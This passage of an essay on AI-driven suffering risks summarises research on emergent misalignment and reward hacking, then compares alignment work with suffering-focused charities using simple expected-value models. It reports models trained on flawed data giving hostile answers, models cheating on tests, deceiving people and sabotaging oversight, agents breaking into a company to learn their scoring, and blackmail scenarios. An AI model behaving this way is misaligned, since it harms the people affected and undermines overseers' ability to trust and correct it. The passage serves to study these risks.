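In 2019, a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed a model's goal. More recent experiments show what models learn when the code works but the training examples or rewards are bad.

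### Hostile answers from insecure code

The best-known experiment is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), who first released their findings in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, and its answers to questions about other subjects also changed.

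Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and used GPT-4o to rate the answers for harm. About 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some said AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models hardly ever did. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

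The model did not become broadly hostile when the users in its training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Nor did a model trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the hostility depends on the intention the examples seem to reveal, since someone who hides flaws in a stranger's code is probably malicious and someone who supplies them to a teacher is not.

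Training on number sequences can also have this effect. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on the 14,927 results without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers such as 666, and GPT-4o again gave some hostile answers, mainly when the question's format resembled the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter version, in which researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations. Training on the remaining data could still make a model misaligned if a misaligned model had generated it.

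These models do not seem to have reversed goals. They usually still refused openly harmful requests, which an AI with reversed values would fulfil. Most of their answers to the eight questions were also harmless, whereas the GPT-2 model with the flipped sign soon wrote nothing but explicit text. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

But we would not expect a goal unrelated to people to produce these hostile answers either. A preference for flawed code, for example, would not by itself give a model any reason to favor enslaving humans.

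### The villain inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which people can recognise. They compared 2.1 million patterns in GPT-4o before and after bad training and picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most. They then artificially strengthened or weakened these patterns to see which changed the model's behaviour.

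The most powerful pattern, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was usually active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other influential patterns were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters when it first learns to predict human writing. They think training on bad answers then strengthens the characters most likely to give such answers, along with those characters' other habits.

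A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of acting as a helpful assistant and a 0.1% chance of acting as a villain. The villain hides flaws in code 80% of the time, and the assistant does so 1% of the time. If training worked like updating on evidence, each flawed example would multiply the odds of the villain by 80, and after two examples the villain would be about six times as likely as the assistant. Real training is much more gradual. When users ask for flawed code, however, both characters supply it, so the odds hardly change. This would explain why the model trained on requested flaws did not become hostile.

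Wang and colleagues got similar results by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including medicine, law and car maintenance. They also used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. That reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Safety training cannot be the whole cause, since the effect also appeared in models without it. Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had previously only learned to predict text.

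*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) reports similar patterns in four models with public weights. When the researchers strengthened a single pattern in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

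Language models seem to learn characters with strong views about people before any alignment work begins. Tomasik's assumption that an AI nobody had tried to align would not care about minds may therefore be wrong, and his risk curve may start well above zero. This inference is uncertain because a model that can imitate a villain does not necessarily have a villain's goals.

The villain also looks more like a cruel or domineering person than like human values reversed. Strengthening the toxic persona in GPT-4o made it recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcastic patterns did produce factual errors. A single reversal inside the model probably wouldn't have such varied effects.

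### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk studies characters

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies such characters in one of its two main research streams; the other is on safe Pareto improvements. Niels Warncke, one of Betley's co-authors, leads the research on characters, according to the center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of tendencies that go together. If cruelty goes together with some milder fault in human writing, a developer who accidentally encourages that fault in a model might get the cruelty as well. The Center used to study mainly suffering that results from conflict, but it now also studies sadism, spite and punitiveness in their own right. It would prefer misaligned AIs to be indifferent rather than malicious.

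The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges that the approach is a bet on powerful AIs resembling today's. Powerful AIs might have characters unlike any human's, or enough training might produce the same tendencies whatever character the model started with. The Center thinks its account fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This could become a serious limitation if developers do more of that kind of reinforcement learning.

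### A coherent villain or a damaged assistant?

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that bad training damages a model's good character, and they doubt that it creates a coherent evil one. After such training, the models they studied described themselves inconsistently and were only about as good as chance at recognising their own writing. Training models to recognise their own writing reduced later misalignment, which suggests that a firmer sense of being the assistant offers some protection.

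The disagreement matters for s-risks because causing vast suffering deliberately requires persistent goals. An AI with coherent malicious goals might still want to torment people after a thousand years in power. If training instead left the AI inconsistent, it might recommend slavery in one answer and kindness in the next. Such a system would probably also struggle to take over the world, and if it did succeed, its earlier answers would be a poor guide to the goals it would settle on.

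*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also raises some doubt about how robust the effect is. It reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were similar in length, researchers could make the model misaligned again after each cure.

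The effect of suppressing a model's villain persona depends on how the model is trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses experiments in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Blocking the villain persona's pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while blocking a random pattern reduced them only to 4.4%. But when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights, pushing the model away from the villain persona *increased* misalignment from about 24% to 51%. The persona therefore seems to explain some cases of emergent misalignment but not all.

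Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from the model's internal activity before the bad training. This fits the idea that bad training draws on something already in the model, whether or not that is a character.

### Cures that may only hide the problem

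Wang and colleagues found that this kind of misalignment was easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs, training it on 120 secure ones removed nearly all the misalignment. Using 120 examples of good health advice instead left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with code. This suggests that the misalignment did not come from a deeply held goal, which one would expect to be harder to remove.

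*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives reason to be more careful. It tests three remedies:

- mixing harmless examples into the bad data;
- training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- inoculation prompting, in which an instruction during training asks for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer suggests a bad character.

Each of these methods could make a model pass ordinary tests but still leave it broadly misaligned in situations that resemble the bad training data. Intervening on the model's internals may work better. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes earlier work in which suppressing unwanted concepts during training reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in one model.

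The situation that matters most for s-risks is one in which nobody can stop the AI. Developers cannot train a model in that situation, so a fix that works only in situations similar to those in training might fail there.

### What models learn from cheating

Developers reward models for passing automatic tests, and models sometimes find ways to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests.

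In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models. They gave the models difficult programming problems with tests that could be cheated. In one version, they described the cheats in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about cheating.

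Most of the models learned to cheat, but their misalignment was weak and uneven. The worst runs in the first version had average misalignment rates of 4% to 6.4% over six tests. One run in the second version reached 12.8%, but nearly 11 of those points came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. On questions like Betley's, only 2.5% of its answers were misaligned.

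Even these figures are hard to interpret. A version of the same model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned during training. Two of the four models became more misaligned from the documents alone, before they had cheated, so some of the effect may come from reading about cheating. Anthropic had not found this. Golechha and colleagues did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones, so their results do not refute Anthropic's.

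OpenAI's results were broadly similar. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming problems gave no misaligned answers on the main test, which checked for malice and encouragement of crime. But the models deceived people more, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

Learning to cheat seems to make models dishonest more reliably than it makes them hateful. We would expect this from an AI whose goal is high scores, since it has a reason to deceive whoever checks its work but no reason to hurt anyone else. Such an AI could be very dangerous, but after a takeover it would be indifferent to suffering.

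### Scores, praise and dull work

The clearest sign of goals unrelated to people comes from long tasks. *Systematic runaway optimiser like LLM failure modes* describes scenarios in which language models had to balance several objectives and keep some quantities near a target. The models often did well at first, but in some trials they later ignored the targets and maximised one quantity without limit. This is the paperclip maximiser's behaviour on a tiny scale. The result weakens the objection that only game-playing programs would behave like maximisers, although the tasks were artificial and the models succeeded throughout some trials.

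During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how they were being scored.

Models also have preferences that nobody meant to give them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work and preferred tasks that resembled what they wrote when left alone. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models. The training objectives did not explain many of the preferences, and none involved hurting anyone.

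The same models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even when those answers would help. A desire for approval concerns people, so it could become a distorted human goal, such as the wish for constant praise that one of Greenblatt's readers imagined. That would be harmless unless the AI wanted praise from real minds.

### Good values and independence

An AI may also learn human values well but not accept human control. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models trained on written principles that describe a virtuous agent, a subordinate agent, or a generic agent. The table shows how often a Claude model judged each model's answers to be dangerous on three subjects.

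| Subject | Virtuous | Subordinate | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from oversight | 46.7% | 6.7% | 35.4% |
| Gaining more capabilities | 75.0% | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| Acquiring power | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% |

Virtue made the model only somewhat more dangerous than generic principles did, while subordination made it much safer on the first two subjects. This supports Davidson's view that a takeover would be stronger evidence of failed deference than of bad values in general. But if an AI that had generally good values but did not defer to people had a slightly wrong idea of a good life, it would be the kind Tomasik fears, because it would care about minds and would not let people correct it.

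### Blackmail and games

Some experiments test directly whether models will threaten or harm others. In 2025, Anthropic gave models a goal and access to a company's information, then put an obstacle in their way. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to prevent something that was about to happen. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey, reprints part of Anthropic's report, including the company's statement that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

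Blackmail is poor evidence of spite, because a blackmailer who gets what he wants has no further reason to carry out the threat. A model might also remove the obstacle harmlessly if it could. The experiment is more relevant to conflict between AIs, because a model with almost any goal might threaten a rival if the threat seemed likely to work.

Games with points can separate spite from self-interest more clearly. Economists often use a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a player with *x* points values an outcome that gives the other player *y* points at

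*x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here *α* measures how much the player dislikes being behind and *β* how much it dislikes being ahead. A player with a negative *β* enjoys being ahead and might give up some of its own payoff to increase its lead.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) had language models divide money between themselves and others. Most models preferred equal shares and seemed more averse to inequality than humans typically are, which is the opposite of spite. But they gave more weight to their own payoff when the researchers hid the social context, so their preference for fairness may not be robust.

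*neuralFOMO* (2025) looks for envy and finds that some models give up points to reduce another's advantage, while others maximise their own score. Giving up points this way need not be spiteful. Suppose a model has four points and its rival ten, and it can give up one point to take three from the rival. The gap would shrink from six to four, so the model would do this if *α* were above one half, even if it also disliked being ahead. A spiteful model would keep giving up points to lower its rival's score after it had overtaken the rival.

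Models differ a great deal in how they treat others. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models from seven developers. The models behaved alike when they had to compete or coordinate, but not when they could cooperate. So which AI took over might matter as much as how AIs behave on average.

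Apparent kindness may also have a selfish motive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some models made generous offers, but the models' reasoning showed concern about refusal. Nobody could refuse an AI's offer after a takeover, so this kind of generosity might disappear.

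*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* finds that models that reason step by step cooperate less than other models and do less to punish those who break the rules. These results suggest that more reasoning makes models more self-interested but not more spiteful. That is discouraging for people who hope AIs will be generous, but the reduced punishment is mildly reassuring about vengefulness, since a vengeful player would give up points to punish someone.

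### From answers to goals

In most of these experiments, a model answers a question or plays a short game, which is very different from pursuing a goal for centuries. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

Some of the hostility may be role-play. A model trained on many stories about evil AIs can imitate their answers to a question about ruling the world. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes a character from the underlying model, which can produce many characters. One reader of its case for persona research replied that this view is becoming outdated, because training models to act and see the results of their actions gives them a more stable central character. If so, the hostile character might be a passing role or an early version of the one that would rule the world.

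The researchers also produced most of the hostile models on purpose, often with synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by humans, broad misalignment appeared only in models that were slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. The reported rates therefore show what bad training can do, but they don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong.

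Rates of bad behaviour in staged scenarios need similar caution. Anthropic notes that it deliberately searches for interesting failures and often adapts the scenario to particular models, so a lower rate for another model may mean only that nobody found a scenario that triggers the behaviour in it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

No experiment has shown what a model would do with unchecked power. The evidence that models can adopt hostile characters comes mainly from experiments that trained them on bad examples, while the evidence that they can learn to seek high scores comes mainly from experiments that rewarded them for results. Future AIs will learn from both human writing and rewards, and nobody knows which will influence their goals more.

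### Experiments that could separate the answers

A better test would be to offer a misaligned model choices that give it no other benefit and see which ones it would make sacrifices for. The table shows the choices we would expect from each kind of goal.

| Choice | Unrelated goals | Distorted human goals | Reversed goals | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to spare someone pain | No | Usually yes | No | No |
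| Pay to cause someone pain | No | Usually no | Yes | Yes, if the victim minds |
| Pay to stop a program from collecting blue squares | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pay to make people seem happy without being happy | No | Perhaps | No | No |

The blue squares help distinguish reversed goals from spite. Nobody cares about blue squares, so an AI with reversed goals would ignore them, while a spiteful one would want to hinder the program that collects them. A model might give the expected answers because it is playing a role, so researchers would have to repeat the choices during long tasks where the model had other work to do, and check whether it consistently gave something up to get the outcome it chose.

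Other experiments could show whether a model gives hostile answers because it is playing a villain or because its ability to play the assistant is damaged. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its ability to imitate different characters. If the model still became hostile, damage to that ability could not be the whole explanation.

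Researchers could also train copies of one model on different mixtures of text and rewarded tasks. If failures shifted from hostile answers towards score-seeking as the share of rewarded tasks increased, future AIs would more likely be indifferent than malicious. Macé and colleagues also want to know whether the goals a system picks up early in training still influence it much later. If they do not, removing an early spiteful tendency would achieve little, and finding one would be less alarming.

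In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes measuring properties of current models that could contribute to s-risks. One measurement could partly show how a model would treat others if its power were unchecked. Researchers could offer the model the same choices in simulated worlds where others are less and less able to resist it. A model that made sacrifices to spare others pain only while they could retaliate would be acting out of prudence rather than concern for them. The test would be informative only if the model did not realise that the worlds were simulated, which will be harder to ensure as models become more capable.

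## How alignment work and suffering-focused work compare

Someone who wants less suffering in a world with powerful AI could try to make a takeover less likely, or to make it less terrible if it happened. Alignment work mainly does the former. DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Alignment may not be enough to prevent astronomical suffering, because an aligned AI does what some group of people want. It would help them even if they were malevolent, or wanted to fill other planets with wild animals.

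Near misses are a risk of partial progress on alignment, so they aren't evidence that a complete solution would fail. The claim that even perfect alignment would not be enough depends mostly on who controls the AI and whether rivals threaten it.

Alignment is not necessary for avoiding vast suffering either, because a misaligned AI might take over and never cause it. For example, the AI might find that workers that feel no pain need fewer resources, but humanity would have to be lucky for that to happen. DiGiovanni's more useful claim is that developers might be able to rule out the worst outcomes without solving alignment. They might need only coarse control over an AI's preferences and over early decisions that would limit its later ones. They might be able to remove spite from an AI, or give it a surrogate goal, even if they could not stop it from seeking power.

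Alignment work can still be a good way to reduce s-risks even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing them. To choose between alignment work and suffering-focused work, people need to know how much suffering each would prevent for the same effort.

### The option-value argument

The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for preventing extinction first, because people today may be wrong about what matters most. If humanity survives, later generations can think about the question for much longer and act on their conclusions, which might include that preventing suffering matters most. Extinction would permanently end that possibility. On this argument, even someone who now cares most about s-risks should help humanity survive, because survival would do more good if they are wrong than harm if they are right.

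DiGiovanni replies that if AI systems permanently disempower humanity, the survivors may reach wise conclusions but will be unable to act on them. People might also settle space before they reach such conclusions. A colony 1,000 light years away would need at least 2,000 years to send a question to Earth and receive the answer, so the colonies would struggle to agree on anything, including preventing suffering.

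The option is also most valuable in futures where people reflect carefully for centuries and are willing to change course, but those people would probably avoid most kinds of vast suffering anyway. The worst futures are more likely to come from people or AIs that never reflect at all.

DiGiovanni's reply is a good argument against the idea that survival alone should come first. But it also supports work on alignment, because a takeover destroys humanity's options whether or not anyone dies. A suffering-focused project that made a takeover less cruel would not restore those options. DiGiovanni answers that this may not matter if s-risks are easier to prevent than an AI's desire to disempower people, or if a particular researcher is better at preventing them. Choosing between the two kinds of work therefore requires some estimate of how much each would achieve, not just the option-value argument.

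### A simple model

Let *T* be the chance of a takeover, *sT* the expected suffering under AI rule, and *sH* the expected suffering under human rule. An alignment project lowers the chance of takeover by *a*, so it averts *a*(*sT* − *sH*). A suffering-focused project removes a fraction *c* of the suffering that would follow a takeover, so it averts *T* × *c* × *sT*.

The table uses invented inputs.

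| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of takeover, *T* | 0.3 |
| Cut in that chance from the alignment project, *a* | 0.001 |
| Fraction of suffering under takeover that the suffering-focused project removes, *c* | 0.01 |
| Expected suffering under AI rule, *sT* | 10 |
| Expected suffering under human rule, *sH* | 4 |

The alignment project averts 0.006 units of suffering and the suffering-focused project averts 0.03, five times as much. If *c* were 0.001, the suffering-focused project would avert 0.003, half as much as the alignment project. The two projects avert equal amounts when *c* is *a*(1 − *sH*/*sT*)/*T*, which is 0.002 with these inputs. Choosing between them would then require knowing whether the suffering-focused project would remove more or less than one part in 500 of the suffering under AI rule, and nobody can estimate *c* that precisely.

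The model still helps show which disagreements matter. Alignment work prevents suffering only if AI rule would cause more suffering than human rule. If *sH* were 12, because cruel or indifferent people would control the AI, the alignment project would add 0.002 units of suffering. The suffering-focused project would still avert 0.03 units, because its benefit does not depend on what humans would have done.

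That project depends on a takeover being reasonably likely. It would avert 0.09 units if *T* were 0.9, but only 0.003 if *T* were 0.03, in which case the alignment project would be better. People who are pessimistic about alignment may also expect a smaller *a*, since extra research does little if the problem is hopeless. They would then have two reasons to prefer suffering-focused work.

### Adding a near miss

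The example so far assumes that the alignment project only replaces AI rule with human rule. Suppose it also makes a near miss slightly more likely, by moving 0.00001 of probability from an ordinary takeover, with 10 units of suffering, to one with 1,000. This adds 0.00001 × (1,000 − 10), or 0.0099 units of expected suffering. Without this effect, the project averted 0.006 units, so it now increases expected suffering by 0.0039 units, even though it is 100 times as likely to prevent a takeover as to cause a near miss.

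The project's expected harm would equal its expected benefit if it raised the probability of a near miss by about six in a million. No estimate of near-miss risk is close to that precise.

If near misses were already a danger, an alignment project that caught sign errors might instead reduce the probability of one by the same 0.00001. It would then avert 0.0159 units rather than add 0.0039. People who care about suffering should therefore focus more on what an alignment project does than on whether the world needs more alignment work.

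People who distrust very small probabilities might ignore the near miss and keep the original figures. DiGiovanni notes this objection but doubts that s-risks as a whole are improbable enough for it to apply. That may be right, but it is harder to argue that one particular kind of near miss is probable enough.

### What different moral views recommend

So far the model includes only suffering, but on most moral views happiness, love, knowledge or other good things also matter. If human rule would bring 100 units of good and AI rule none, the alignment project adds 0.1 units of good in expectation.

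How much this matters depends on the exchange rate, *r*, which is the number of units of good needed to outweigh one unit of suffering under a given moral view. Measured in units of good, the alignment project is worth 0.1 + 0.006*r* and the suffering-focused project is worth 0.03*r*, so the suffering-focused project is worth more when *r* is above about 4.2. If the near miss is included, the alignment project is worth 0.1 − 0.0039*r*, and the threshold falls to about 3.

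| Moral view | Exchange rate | Without the near miss | With the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | 1 | Alignment, 0.106 to 0.03 | Alignment, 0.096 to 0.03 |
| Mixed | 4 | Alignment, 0.124 to 0.12 | Suffering-focused work, 0.12 to 0.084 |
| Strongly suffering-focused | 100 | Suffering-focused work, 3 to 0.7 | Suffering-focused work, and alignment does harm |

Classical utilitarians give equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal weight, so they favor alignment work because of the large amount of good under human rule. They could still choose suffering-focused work if it were effective enough. In the version without the near miss, *c* would have to be above about 3.5%.

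People with mixed views have the hardest choice, because a tiny change in the assumptions can reverse the result. For strongly suffering-focused people, the main uncertainty is whether alignment work helps at all. If the near miss is included, alignment work does more harm than good by the standards of anyone whose exchange rate is above about 26.

Exchange rates are hard to state because there are no agreed units. DiGiovanni describes two people considering an action that would lead to one more experience of kidney stones and a thousand more of falling in love. If only one of them approves, the other is more suffering-focused. This ranks the two people but does not give either of them an exchange rate.

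On one kind of negative utilitarianism, no amount of good can outweigh certain forms of suffering, so its supporters would pick whichever project averted more of that suffering. Other people accept the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one. On this view, most of the 100 units of good would count for nothing, because they belong to people who do not exist yet.

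Present people's happiness still matters under the Asymmetry, however. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive today in expectation, someone who accepts the Asymmetry could support alignment work for their sake.

A more common view is that each additional happy life adds less value as the population grows, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the one before. If this reduced the 100 units of good to 10, the weight on suffering at which the two projects tie, leaving out the near miss, would fall from 4.2 to about 0.42. Even someone who weighted a unit of suffering the same as a unit of good would then choose the suffering-focused project.

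### How good would the future be?

The amount of good under human rule matters as much as the exchange rate. In their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, privately expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. If that ratio held under human rule, the exchange rate at which the two kinds of work tie, leaving out the near miss, would rise from 4.2 to about 170,000, and nearly everyone should choose alignment.

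Althaus and Gloor think that ratio is far too high, even if extreme happiness and extreme suffering matter equally. They expect more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more, but they think a ratio that extreme would need an enormous amount of evidence, and that people may be too optimistic because horrible futures are unpleasant to think about. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so a typical future is less likely to be good than the average suggests.

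They also propose a test for work that prevents extinction. By a person's own values, such work is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than that person's exchange rate. For example, if an asteroid that would wipe out all intelligent life on Earth were deflected, the future in the model would contain 70 units of good and 5.8 units of suffering on average, a ratio of about 12. Someone with an exchange rate of 20 would therefore expect that future to be worse than an empty one.

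But the same person would still support the alignment project if it did not risk a near miss, because without the project, the alternative to human rule is a takeover with 10 units of suffering rather than an empty universe. People who disagree about whether human survival is good in expectation can therefore agree that a takeover would be worse than human rule.

Althaus and Gloor want suffering-focused people to cooperate with those who hope for a long and flourishing future, and to concentrate on what might go wrong in that future. They do not conclude that anyone should oppose efforts to save humanity. Their reasons are practical as well as moral, since both groups would lose if they obstructed each other.

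### Choosing under moral uncertainty

People unsure of their exchange rate might choose what is good on the widest range of moral views. DiGiovanni thinks this supports preventing s-risks, because severe suffering is bad on most views, but those views differ on what is good. This is a fair reason to do some suffering-focused work, but it does not show that such work should come first. Without the near miss, the alignment project is also good at every exchange rate.

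The result of averaging over moral views depends on the units. Suppose someone thinks the exchange rate is equally likely to be 1 or 10, which averages to 5.5. Measured in units of good, the suffering-focused project is then worth 0.165 and the alignment project 0.133.

Measuring both projects in units of suffering reverses the recommendation, even though the person's beliefs have not changed. A unit of good is then worth either one unit of suffering or a tenth of one, which averages to 0.55. The alignment project is worth 0.061 and the suffering-focused project only 0.03. The view that suffering matters ten times as much has more influence when the projects are measured in units of good than in units of suffering, and neither choice of unit is obviously neutral.

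Althaus and Gloor mention an alternative, in which a person imagines a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible it seems. Someone evenly divided between two views might then split their donations equally, without converting one view's units into the other's. The members could also make deals. Suffering-focused members might vote for alignment research if it went to designs that made near misses less likely, and the other members would give up little by agreeing.

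The same reasoning applies to groups that disagree. DiGiovanni imagines some people lobbying governments against space exploration while others lobby for it. If the two campaigns cancel out, both sides have wasted their money, and they would have done better to agree on a safer way to explore space.

### Who does suffering-focused work?

At least two small charities make s-risks a central concern. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including in animals and possible artificial minds, according to its *About us* page. Its *Transparency* page reports that volunteers ran the organisation without any expenses in 2013 and that it spent $28,422 in 2014. Its *Team* page now lists nine staff, four research affiliates and eight summer fellows for 2026.

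The other charity, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), said in a funding appeal that its past budget was about $125,000 a year and announced four new team members. A reader wondered how seven people could work for so little. One of the founders replied that several were part-time, that pay was moderate and that he did not need a regular salary.

| | Center on Long-Term Risk | Center for Reducing Suffering |
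|---|---|---|
| People | Nine staff, six of them researchers | Seven people, equal to about five full-time staff |
| Money | Sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 target budget | Expected a 2026 budget of at least $200,000 |
| Donors | Individuals and institutions | Individuals only |
| Main work | AI personas, safe Pareto improvements, and when to intervene | Suffering-focused ethics, s-risk research and outreach |

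The $400,000 is the Center on Long-Term Risk's fundraising goal, not its whole budget. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the money would help it hire one to three researchers to run experiments, another to study when to intervene, and someone to coordinate its community. It would also pay for computing and maintain a year's reserves.

The Center also described unpublished experiments on whether AIs become spiteful if they train on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It has begun drafting policies that would encourage AI companies to use safe Pareto improvements.

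The Center for Reducing Suffering spends more of its effort on ideas and recruitment. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists plans for a second introductory fellowship on s-risks, a book by Magnus Vinding, more events and some videos.

The field is small, so the same names keep appearing. Tobias Baumann, who proposed surrogate goals and the typology of s-risks, is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk and works for the Center for Reducing Suffering. Tomasik, Oesterheld and Kokotajlo all advise the Center on Long-Term Risk. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

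The Center on Long-Term Risk has also lost senior staff. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025. Mia Taylor, who then led its research for six months, left that August for Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, but she remains a trustee of the center. According to the center's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), she expected to do more good by working on other problems affecting the long-term future. Her choice is weak evidence about a whole field, but few people knew the research better.

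### Does neglect make the work more valuable?

When few people work on a problem, the best opportunities are more likely to still be available. If each doubling of spending did the same amount of good, an extra dollar would do 100 times as much good in a field that spent $1 million a year as in one that spent $100 million. This would give suffering-focused work a large advantage if doubling its spending did about as much good as doubling spending on alignment.

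But other people may do the same work for different reasons. DiGiovanni's example is political polarisation. Reducing it might lower s-risks, but many people already try to because they want better government.

Research on emergent misalignment is a case closer to AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small charity, contributed to the original experiments, which OpenAI, Anthropic and many others then followed up. The Center also led work on inoculation prompting, which Anthropic found helped against both reward hacking and the misalignment that reward hacking causes. The Center may have drawn attention to a problem that larger organisations would otherwise have studied later.

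This is a success for the Center, but AI companies already have commercial reasons not to sell a model that praises Nazis. More funding for this research may therefore achieve less than the charity's size suggests. Companies have less reason to prepare for a war between superintelligent AIs, so work on safe Pareto improvements is probably more neglected.

Neglect can also be a bad sign if people have considered a problem and decided they could not solve it. Althaus and Gloor offer a less discouraging explanation in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. Thinking about terrible suffering can be demotivating or depressing, while work on human survival also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. This may well explain why few people study s-risks, but it is not evidence that those who do can prevent them.

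### Is it easier to prevent the worst outcomes?

Althaus and Gloor think preventing terrible outcomes could be easier than creating a wonderful future. A wonderful future requires many things to go right, while avoiding the worst outcomes might require only a rough change of direction. But alignment work also aims to prevent a bad outcome, an AI takeover. Their argument therefore gives more reason to think suffering-focused work is easier than building a utopia than to think it is easier than alignment work.

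DiGiovanni writes that alignment may require new ways to understand what happens inside large neural networks, and that even then it might be very hard to bring the chance of failure close to zero. But he thinks researchers might be able to remove a few dangerous tendencies much sooner. He adds that malevolent people may be easier to predict than AIs, so keeping such people out of power might be easier still.

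Developers who cannot make an AI defer to people may also be unable to remove its spite, because they would be using the same training methods and might be deceived in the same way. Some apparent cures for emergent misalignment only hide it. These developers could succeed only if spite were much easier to remove than power-seeking, and experiments have not yet shown that it is.

Two common arguments for working on s-risks are also in some tension. Althaus and Gloor point out that vast suffering could be fairly likely because it could arise in many ways, even if each one is improbable. If there are 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18.2%. But completely eliminating one of them would lower the total only to about 17.4%.

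DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on the worst outcomes assumes that a few causes account for much of the expected suffering. If one scenario accounted for half of it, a project that halved the chance of that scenario would remove a quarter of the total. The more evenly the expected suffering is spread over many causes, the harder it is for a small organisation to have a large effect.

### Work that serves both aims

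The suffering-focused project in the model helps only after an AI takeover, but human rule contributes almost as much expected suffering as AI rule does. AI rule contributes 3 units (0.3 × 10) and human rule 2.8 (0.7 × 4). A project that reduced suffering by 1% in both cases would avert 0.058 units, nearly twice as much as one that worked only after a takeover.

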